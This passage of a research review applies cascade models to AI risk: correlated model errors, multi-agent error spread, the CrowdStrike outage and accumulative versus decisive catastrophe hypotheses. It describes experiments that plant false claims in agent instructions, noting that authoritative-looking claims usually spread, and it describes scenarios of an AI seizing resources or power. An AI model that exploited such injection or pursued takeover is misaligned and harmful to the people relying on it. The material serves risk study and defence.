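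Most of these studies simulate a failure using real balance sheets but do not compare the simulated cascade with a real one, whereas Dobson and Carreras did so for power lines. When researchers do not know who lent to whom, they have to reconstruct the loans from incomplete data. By the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, filling the gaps by spreading loans evenly could make a sparse network look dense and reverse its apparent response to a shock.

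Using a contagion model outside banking raises further doubts. *Systemic Risk and Default Cascades in Global Equity Markets* (2026) applies the Gai–Kapadia model to shares. A simulated shock to one Brazilian company spread to other Brazilian shares but did not reach those in developed markets, and the cascade ended after a few rounds. This result is reassuring only if the links between share prices behave like debts, but a fall in one company's share price does not oblige another company to pay anything.

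### What the parts would be in an AI application

To use any of these models on AI, an analyst has to decide what counts as a node, a link and a failure. The following choices are possibilities, not established practice:

| Model | AI scenario | Node | Link | λ or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process | Errors spread among AI agents | An agent's task | One agent uses another's output | Average number of further tasks that each error spoils |
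| Watts | AI companies abandon a safety test | A company | A rival it watches | Share of rivals that must abandon the test before it follows |
| Buldyrev | Power stations and AI control systems rely on each other | A station or a control system | Supply of electricity or control | Loss of the partner, or of contact with the main cluster |
| Financial contagion | Data-centre owners default on their loans | A lender or an AI company | A loan | The lender's capital |

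Suppose each AI agent sends its work to three others, and each recipient has a 30% chance of accepting an error. Then λ is 0.9, and one error spoils ten tasks on average. If better checking lowered the 30% to 20%, λ would fall to 0.6 and the average to 2.5 tasks. If every agent instead had a fourth recipient and checking did not improve, λ would rise to 1.2, and some errors would spread without limit. This calculation can help a company see which safeguard matters, but the 30% is invented. Researchers have only begun to measure how errors spread between AI agents, and the blackout data suggest that they should measure the later stages of spread separately from the first.

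A shared AI model is harder to represent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that small defects in a foundation model, a general model that many products build on, can spread to every setting that uses it. These defects do not have to pass from one user to another.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and an update makes it give wrong answers in all of them. The hospitals report the errors one after another within an hour. An analyst using the timing method from the blackout studies would count one initial failure and 99 that followed, estimate λ at 0.99, and might then expect an error at any single hospital to spread to about 100 hospitals. The true λ between hospitals could be zero, in which case releasing updates to a few hospitals first would help more than cutting the connections between them.

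Watts's model suits decisions such as whether to keep a costly safety test, but he derived his formula for very large networks, and the AI industry has too few leading companies for it to apply. An analyst can instead work through the companies one by one. For example, six companies might all watch one another. One abandons a test, and each of the other five has its own threshold for following, set at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its rivals. The company with the 20% threshold follows first, which raises the share to 40% for the next company, and so on until all six have abandoned the test. If the company with the 40% threshold had waited for 50%, only two companies would have abandoned it. A regulator would therefore achieve more by persuading that company to hold out than by persuading the most cautious one, which would abandon the test only after all the others had.

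The comparison by Korkali and colleagues suggests first asking whether a power station keeps running when its AI control system fails. If staff can take over, connecting more stations may make the grid safer, but if they can't, the vulnerable version in that comparison is closer to the truth. Kolt and colleagues describe a possible loop, in which AI systems control the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on.

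The contagion model could quantify one conjectured link in the map of the data-centre boom, from defaults by data-centre owners to a general refusal to lend. This would require data on who has lent how much to whom and how much capital each lender holds. The modelled shocks would also have to include falling share prices, since the Austrian results suggest that common holdings and direct loans reinforce each other.

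None of the four models includes an intelligent adversary who adapts as the cascade unfolds, and none converts failed nodes into deaths. Even a cascade that shut down every data centre would need further steps, perhaps through hospitals or food distribution, before it could kill 10% of humanity. The analyst would have to estimate those steps separately, probably by judgement, as Carlsmith did for his premises.

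## Evidence of correlated and spreading failure in AI systems

To apply a cascade model to AI, an analyst needs to know how often AI systems fail together because they share a weakness, how often one system's error causes another to fail, and how quickly someone corrects the error. Studies from 2025 and 2026 supply some of these numbers, but almost all come from tests and simulations, so applying them to hospitals, banks or power grids requires inference.

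### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway. The answers came from two public leaderboards.

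| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

On HELM, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5 points. A hospital that buys models from two leading companies to avoid shared errors may therefore get less protection than it expects.

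Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés and simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose whom to interview at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Shared error doesn't account for the whole gap, because some applicants suited the job badly and careful human recruiters would also have turned them down.

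Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, although a user could not have known in advance which model that would be.

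Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others, even if the models have no flaw in common. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so an analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 9% of questions, when the correct figure is 13%.

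Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, accounting for each question's estimated difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question can look hard because all the models share a mistake. When they analysed OpenAI's models on their own, they found almost no excess correlation, but it reappeared among those models as they added other companies' models. They also proved that any pattern of joint failures can be explained away by some hidden factor, so the amount of "excess" correlation depends on what the analyst treats as normal.

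The reason models fail together matters more for the remedy than for the size of the loss. If ten hospitals ask ten different models the same hard question and all ten answer wrongly, the patients suffer the same harm whatever the reason. But changing suppliers helps only if the cause is a flaw that some suppliers' models do not have.

### What shared errors do to voting and backups

Combining forecasts cancels out some of their errors, but only if the errors differ. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a single source.

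That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people pick probabilities at random and independently, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the questions turn out yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86 even though they share no flaw. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

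Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT's release. He found no clear effect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

For a group of *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

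In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million would be equivalent to only about 1.5. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error.

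Backups have the same problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The researchers used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, then ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million random test cases.

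At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced 115 such cases. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the tool or the programming language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

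Majority voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one case in a million. Multiplying the individual failure rates would therefore understate the risk by a factor of several hundred, and treating backups as useless would overstate it about threefold.

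The experiment covered one program with an unusually precise specification, and the failures of an AI system in a hospital might overlap more or less than these did. But it shows how to measure the overlap, and a company could repeat it on its own software before relying on a backup.

### Errors that pass between AI agents

A weakness shared by several AI systems is a common cause of their failures. To estimate the λ of a branching process, an analyst also needs to know how often one agent's error causes another agent to make one. Researchers measure this by planting an error in a group of agents that read one another's work.

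Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly compared a common cause with a domino effect in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They arranged agents in six ways, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely, and tested each arrangement with three open models of different sizes. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several documents.

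When all the agents that read the task saw the same false fact, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In these groups, most of the damage came from the shared source and relatively little from errors spreading between agents. The largest model was the most accurate without the false fact, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents saw it, so greater ability did not make it robust.

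Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, seem to have found the opposite. They built groups of AI agents with six popular frameworks and planted one false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the claim, even in some groups where one agent's job was to review the others' work.

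Several differences help explain the contrast. Yu and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, while Xie and colleagues measured whether agents relied on the claim. An agent can also use what it already knows to check a false historical fact, but not a false claim about where a company keeps its data. Agents also tend to trust their own instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely affected the final result, although in one setting it did so in 47% of runs. Claims worded to look authoritative usually got through.

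Where an error began also affected how far it spread. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the rest, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. This resembles Watts's finding that highly connected nodes are the most dangerous places for a cascade to start.

Xie and colleagues then fitted a spreading model to their data. In each round, an agent that relies on the error has a probability β (beta) of passing it to each agent that reads its work, and any agent has a probability δ (delta) of dropping the error. An error grows at first if

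β × ρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. In a group where everyone reads everyone else, it is the number of agents minus one. The fitted values were:

| Arrangement | β (passing the error on) | δ (dropping it) |
|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Layers with links within each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 |

For a mesh of five agents, β × ρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 60 times the rate at which agents drop the error. Each agent in the mesh hears from several others, so a single false message is less likely to persuade it than in a chain, but it also receives more false messages. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise found that densely connected groups were more vulnerable to one faulty agent. Removing links until only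 a chain remained cut the faulty agent's effect by up to 19%.

These values describe small groups and one planted claim. The fit also treats them as constant, whereas λ in the blackout data rose as a cascade went on. Xie and colleagues do not regard the growth condition as a calibrated prediction of risk.

Yu and colleagues tested whether measurements of single agents can predict a whole group's behaviour. They measured how strongly each agent reacts to errors in what it reads, then combined these reactions along the links between agents. Their predictions ranked the situations by vulnerability fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 against measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the links. But their average error in predicting the size of the effect was only slightly smaller than the simpler method's. An analyst might therefore trust such a model more to compare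 two designs than to estimate how much damage either would suffer.

### What reduced the spread

Xie and colleagues also tried to contain the errors by adding a program that splits each message into claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for rewriting. The program kept the final result free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own work. Per successful run, the strictest setting used about 4.5 times as much computation as self-review, and the least computationally demanding setting used about 1.7 times as much.

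The program hardly helped when it could identify false claims but not block them. Only 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% without any protection. Correcting the error at the second step left one round of contaminated work on average, while correcting it at the sixth left almost four.

Repairing the right agent can work nearly as well as repairing all of them. When Yu and colleagues disabled some agents' functions, accuracy fell to 17%. Restoring the one agent their method identified as the source raised it to 31%, compared with 32% for a healthy group. A model that includes only β will therefore overstate the danger in any organisation that checks messages and fixes faulty agents, because recovery also depends on what people build around the agents.

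### Trading and lending

Financial regulators worry that many firms will rely on similar AI systems and so buy or sell at the same time. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify price swings and cash shortages when many agents respond to similar information. The warning describes a possible mechanism rather than a measured effect.

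A month earlier, the Bank was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, as Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported. It has since decided to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test covers how firms would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks and service interruptions, not whether trading agents would all sell together. For trading, the Bank has explored "kill switches" that could halt AI systems, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported. A causal map would show a kill switch as a dampening link.

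Laboratory evidence on herding is mixed. In a classic experiment, each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier participants did, and then trades. An information cascade occurs when participants ignore their own hints and copy the others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, who replaced the original finance professionals with language models. The models followed their own hints 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals' decisions.

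By that measure, replacing human traders with AI could make herding less common. But the models began to cascade when the researchers told them to maximise profit in settings where copying others was profitable, and a real trading firm would probably give its agents the same instruction. The experiment also gives participants different hints, but if many firms' agents read the same news and misinterpret it in the same way, they can all sell at once without copying each other.

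Researchers have also built artificial markets populated by AI agents. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that such markets can behave in many different ways, and that it is hard to predict whether a speculative bubble will form. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates coordination failures between agents, warns that its results are not forecasts of real financial crises. These simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how likely it is in a real market, where regulators can suspend trading and human traders can step in to buy.

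The closest evidence for lending is the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues. If lenders scored applicants with similar models, a person wrongly refused by one bank could be refused by all of them. The banks might also underestimate the risk of the same borrowers, which could weaken many banks at once. The hiring results make both outcomes plausible, but they do not show how much banks' losses would overlap.

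### Power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure

The evidence is even thinner for failures that spread from one system to another. Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 226 sources on the security of advanced AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water, transport and health care. They sorted the sources by topic, with some counted under several topics. They found 157 sources on new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, but only 23 on failures spreading between systems. They call the evidence on these failures comparatively sparse and attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades.

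The counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often failures happen. There may be few studies of AI-driven cascades because such cascades are rare, because operators do not report them, or because AI has not been in control rooms long enough to cause them. An analyst would be wrong to assign them a probability of zero, but has little basis for choosing any particular higher number.

The review describes four ways in which AI failures could cross systems. The evidence behind them differs considerably.

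| How the failure could spread | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Several operators depend on one model or supplier, so a single fault affects them all | Even different models often share errors, as Kim and colleagues found | Observed on test questions; inferred for infrastructure |
| A wrong AI forecast leads to a bad decision, which disrupts connected systems | Planted errors spread among the agents of Xie and colleagues | Simulated in small groups; inferred for infrastructure |
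| AI systems act so quickly that operators cannot intervene in time | Automated decisions take less time than human approval | Inferred |
| AI protection systems react to one another and make a disturbance worse | Control systems can form self-reinforcing loops | Inferred |

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a December 2025 study from a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, also relies on inference. The researchers used two detailed scenarios to explore what could go wrong when agents interact. In the first, agents trade electricity on a smart grid, which uses software to balance supply and demand. The agents might all react in the same way and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. In the second, agents help run a welfare system and gradually produce an informal scoring of citizens that nobody designed.

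Scenarios like these can add links to a causal map, and some suggest experiments. For example, researchers could put trading agents on a simulated grid and measure how often their orders coincide. Until someone runs such experiments under realistic conditions, the scenarios can give an analyst more kinds of failure to consider, but they should not raise the analyst's estimate of how often such failures occur.

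### The CrowdStrike outage

A software failure in 2024, though not an AI failure, shows the effects shared dependence can have. On 19 July the American security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty configuration file that made their computers crash. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already received it could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

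Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations. A model that weighted every computer equally would have underestimated it. By CrowdStrike's count, more than 97% of its customers' Windows machines were working again after six days and about 99% after ten.

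The crash did not spread from one computer to another, so λ between machines was zero, and all 8.5 million failures had a common cause. Disruption did spread within organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the changes, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. The same fault therefore led to very different losses depending on how each company recovered. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages.

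A faulty update to an AI model could reach its users just as quickly. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could restore the old version without visiting customers, and recovery might take hours instead of days. But the fault might also take longer to discover. Everyone in an office notices when the computers crash, whereas a model that recommends slightly wrong doses could go unnoticed for weeks, and withdrawing it would not undo the harm to patients already treated. Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend judging safeguards in critical infrastructure by the time from the start of a failure to its effective containment, not just by how accurately they detect it.

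## Global catastrophic risk frameworks and the accumulative account of AI catastrophe

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk long worked from lists of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. For each hazard they traced a path from the first event to mass death, much as Carlsmith later did for AI. This approach could hide cases where two very different disasters would kill people in the same way.

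### Critical systems, spread and failed prevention

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes describing every catastrophe by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disrupting it past some limit would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems include the physical conditions for life, the organs of the human body, food supplies and power grids.

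A large asteroid impact throws up dust, which air currents carry around the world. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the global food system fails. People fail to prevent the catastrophe because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid. The method of spread matters because a crop failure in one region would not be a global catastrophe. Wind spreads dust, while viruses and computer worms copy themselves and travel through networks that people built. Ideas can also spread danger, as when instructions for making a pathogen circulate online.

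Avin and colleagues classified eight hypothetical catastrophes, including the use of AI as a weapon. They found that asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all cause famine by blocking sunlight. Ways of producing food without sunlight would therefore help against all three, a benefit that a specialist in any one of them might overlook. They caution that such a measure may not be the best one, because it might cost too much or work badly.

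In an AI-driven attack on power grids, the critical systems would include electricity, water and health care, and the attack would spread through digital networks. Prevention could fail because an operator ignores a warning, a company skips a test, or governments have no agreed way to inspect one another's AI projects. Avin and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it. A government that regulates its AI companies while urging them to beat foreign rivals has a similar conflict of interest.

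The classification does not estimate how likely any catastrophe is. Its tables also leave out why prevention failed, because including the reasons would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that began in a laboratory therefore appears as the same scenario as one that began because a government neglected animal diseases, although the two require different safeguards.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

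Another approach divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is an event or process that could cause harm, exposure is who or what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed if it reached them. Suppose a valley with 10,000 residents has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and a flood would kill 5% of them. The expected number of deaths is 1% × 10,000 × 5%, or 5 a year. A dam that halved the chance of a flood would reduce this to 2.5, while warning sirens that cut the death rate to 1% would reduce it to 1.

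If an AI model gives wrong medical advice, the exposed people are the patients whose doctors use it, and their vulnerability depends on how often the doctors check its answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability works less well when they affect one another. For example, a model that thousands of hospitals use is a more attractive target for hackers, so greater exposure also increases the hazard.

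Other researchers instead divide risk into hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a disruption causes far more harm than its direct damage, as when the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Unlike vulnerability, which exists before anything goes wrong, amplification happens only afterwards.

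Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For instance, if countries cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, stopping suddenly would make temperatures rise quickly. AI could create a similar danger if hospital staff forgot how to work without it, because the loss of skill would do little harm until the AI failed.

Researchers who use this four-part division acknowledge several problems with it:

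- Nobody can know every connection in the global system, so analysts can list neither all the possible outcomes nor their probabilities.
- The idea of a hazard striking a vulnerable system fits poorly when hazards develop slowly or trigger one another.
- Any institution that tries to manage the global system becomes part of it and might make things worse.
- Talk of "the system" can hide the fact that a few companies and governments create much of the danger.

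### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh applies this kind of thinking to AI by contrasting two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligent AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI harms gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

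Her example of the decisive hypothesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI takes over computing resources and uses the added capability to take over factories and power grids. Nothing limits its growth the way starvation limits predators that eat too much of their prey. Each gain makes the next one easier and human intervention harder.

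In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each affect one part of society, such as the job market or the news, and their effects combine where these parts connect. Kasirzadeh focuses on economic, political and military systems. In one feedback loop she describes, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

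| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems that cause local disruptions |
| Spread | Quickly through the whole global system | Selectively, through clusters of connected systems |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Gradual loss of resilience, then a trigger |

A catastrophe could fall between the two. For example, years of disinformation and unemployment might leave governments too weak to stop an AI from seizing power.

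### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called MISTER, set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost every activity. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

| Harm | The world in 2040 | Its part in the collapse |
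|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate almost impossible | Deepens divisions and hinders the restoration of order |
| Insecurity | Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens | A cyberattack is the trigger, but the pathogens play no part |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies monitor citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves | Distrust makes a coordinated response harder |
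| Economic destabilization | AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Fragile financial markets crash |
| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling are routine | Adds to the general breakdown, but causes no particular step |

The catastrophe then unfolds as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
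2. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services.
3. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI manipulation, collapse.
4. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
5. Errors in AI systems that used to be minor become serious and spread to health care and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
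7. Recovery becomes extremely difficult, and irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility.

### Whether the collapse would be permanent

The accumulative hypothesis requires an unrecoverable collapse, but the scenario ends with only the possibility of one. It describes a severe global crisis, probably with many deaths, and gives little evidence that survivors could not rebuild.

The plausibility of the later steps depends heavily on what the cyberattack does to the grids. After the 2003 blackout in North America, which affected about 50 million people, utilities restored most of the power within days. If the attack only switched equipment off, engineers might end the blackouts before riots turned into wars. If it destroyed large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, the later steps would be much more plausible. Kasirzadeh does not specify which kind of attack she has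 in mind, and her sequence does not include engineers' efforts to restore power.

The scenario's trigger is also very large. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could set off collapse once society is fragile enough, but simultaneous attacks on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Showing that accumulated harms matter would require comparing the scenario with the same attack in a world without them. If the attack killed 200 million people with the accumulated harms and 150 million without them, those harms would account for only a quarter of the deaths.

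Some of the harms might slow the collapse. In the scenario, the world economy has split by 2040 into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China, and companies have to run separate systems for each. This hurts trade but could stop a software fault or financial panic in one bloc from reaching the other. A government that monitors everyone could probably find the leaders of a riot more easily, though the monitoring would greatly restrict freedom.

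Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more connected and points to Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past, but not to expect it to last longer. Covid-19 is also an example of recovery, since the world economy shrank in 2020 and grew again in 2021. Her reply is stronger if every region collapses, because no undamaged country would be left to send food or engineers.

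### From catastrophe to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often combine. In extinction, no humans survive. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they can never regain meaningful influence over their future.

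Severe disruption does not imply collapse, and collapse does not imply extinction. People live in many different places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an argument for extinction has to explain why every group of survivors would die. A catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would still leave more than 800 million people. Sienicki and Sienicki write the overall probability as

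P(existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q) + r

Here p is the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes after such a catastrophe. The last term, r, is the probability of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. Because the three outcomes can overlap, Q is not the product of the separate probabilities of avoiding each one.

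With made-up values of 10% for p, 80% for Q and 1% for r, the total existential risk is 10% × 20% + 1%, or 3%. An analyst who treated every catastrophe as existential would get 11%. The MISTER scenario mostly supports a higher p, but existential risk also depends on Q, which the scenario hardly addresses.

Q can be low for reasons that have little to do with AI. Some researchers worry that survivors could not industrialise again because people have already burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. Survivors might also live in groups too small and scattered to cooperate, which could lead to extinction long after the original disaster. But they would inherit books, tools and refined metals that the first industrial societies had to produce for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date would not prove that a collapse was permanent.

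People could gradually lose influence without any triggering event if they handed more and more decisions to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until no institution could take the decisions back. Grey and Segerie's section on accumulative systemic risks covers several dangers of this kind, including concentration of power, lock-in of particular values, and enfeeblement, in which people lose skills because AI does their work. Kasirzadeh's definition requires a triggering event and a collapse, so it would exclude a future in which people live comfortably but are permanently powerless.

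### How society might respond

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He examines Kasirzadeh's account and a related one by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and politics. He argues that in both accounts, feedback always makes the danger worse.

History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. A collapse might also affect countries differently because their institutions differ. For example, the European Union's stronger worker protections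 might soften the effects of job losses.

The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh draws accumulating risk as a rising zigzag to allow for partial recoveries, and asks in a footnote when dampening feedback stops being enough. But the scenario includes no successful resistance before the cyberattack, and a public that had lost 40% of its jobs would surely have demanded some response.

But resistance may not make collapse less likely. The Luddites did not stop the spread of machines. Jedlička thinks opposition to AI could lead to violent conflict, and that governments might delay change for decades by suppressing that opposition. In Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop, resistance makes governments more repressive. Whether resistance dampens or reinforces the danger therefore depends on whether governments make concessions or crack down, and neither Jedlička nor Kasirzadeh estimates how often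 each happens.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) similarly argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will be much worse together than separately, and that the combined result will be an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues limitless goals like the paperclip maker's. If rapid AI progress transformed society within weeks, harms would have little time to accumulate.

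Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies how a space mission might fail. He focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside benefits such as better defences against hackers. He considers his account complementary to Kasirzadeh's and thinks the two together strengthen the case for taking such models seriously. Bales and Kasirzadeh draw on different evidence, but both give little attention to what might stop the harms, so their agreement is little help in judging how likely a catastrophe is.

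Other researchers have used Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue for wider research on AI risk. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* applies it to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI. In one of their stories, AI systems become extremely powerful but do not destroy humanity because people align them with human values. Vredenburgh argues that the model must be more complicated to cover other mechanisms of catastrophe. MISTER is an example, because criminals and governments could cause most of its harms with AI systems that do exactly what their users want.

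*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) links the accumulative hypothesis to inequality, poorer learning and unequal access to AI, and compares their possible effects with the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution. The comparison supports a prediction of polarization but not one of unrecoverable collapse, because industrial societies later became much richer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" more narrowly, for harm that builds up over a person's repeated conversations with AI. Evidence of such harm would be a reason to protect users, but it would not show that society was becoming less able to withstand shocks.

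### Whether anyone could monitor or refute the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She regards the complexity as an advantage because it encourages researchers to look for thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. She explains why monitoring would be valuable, but not how to do it. She leaves the choice of thresholds to later work, and the time axis on her graph has no units.

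Without a threshold or a date, the accumulative hypothesis is consistent with almost any history. A year of worsening AI harms would look like accumulation, and improvement would look like one of the partial recoveries the hypothesis allows for. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but even if that is right, both could be very unlikely.

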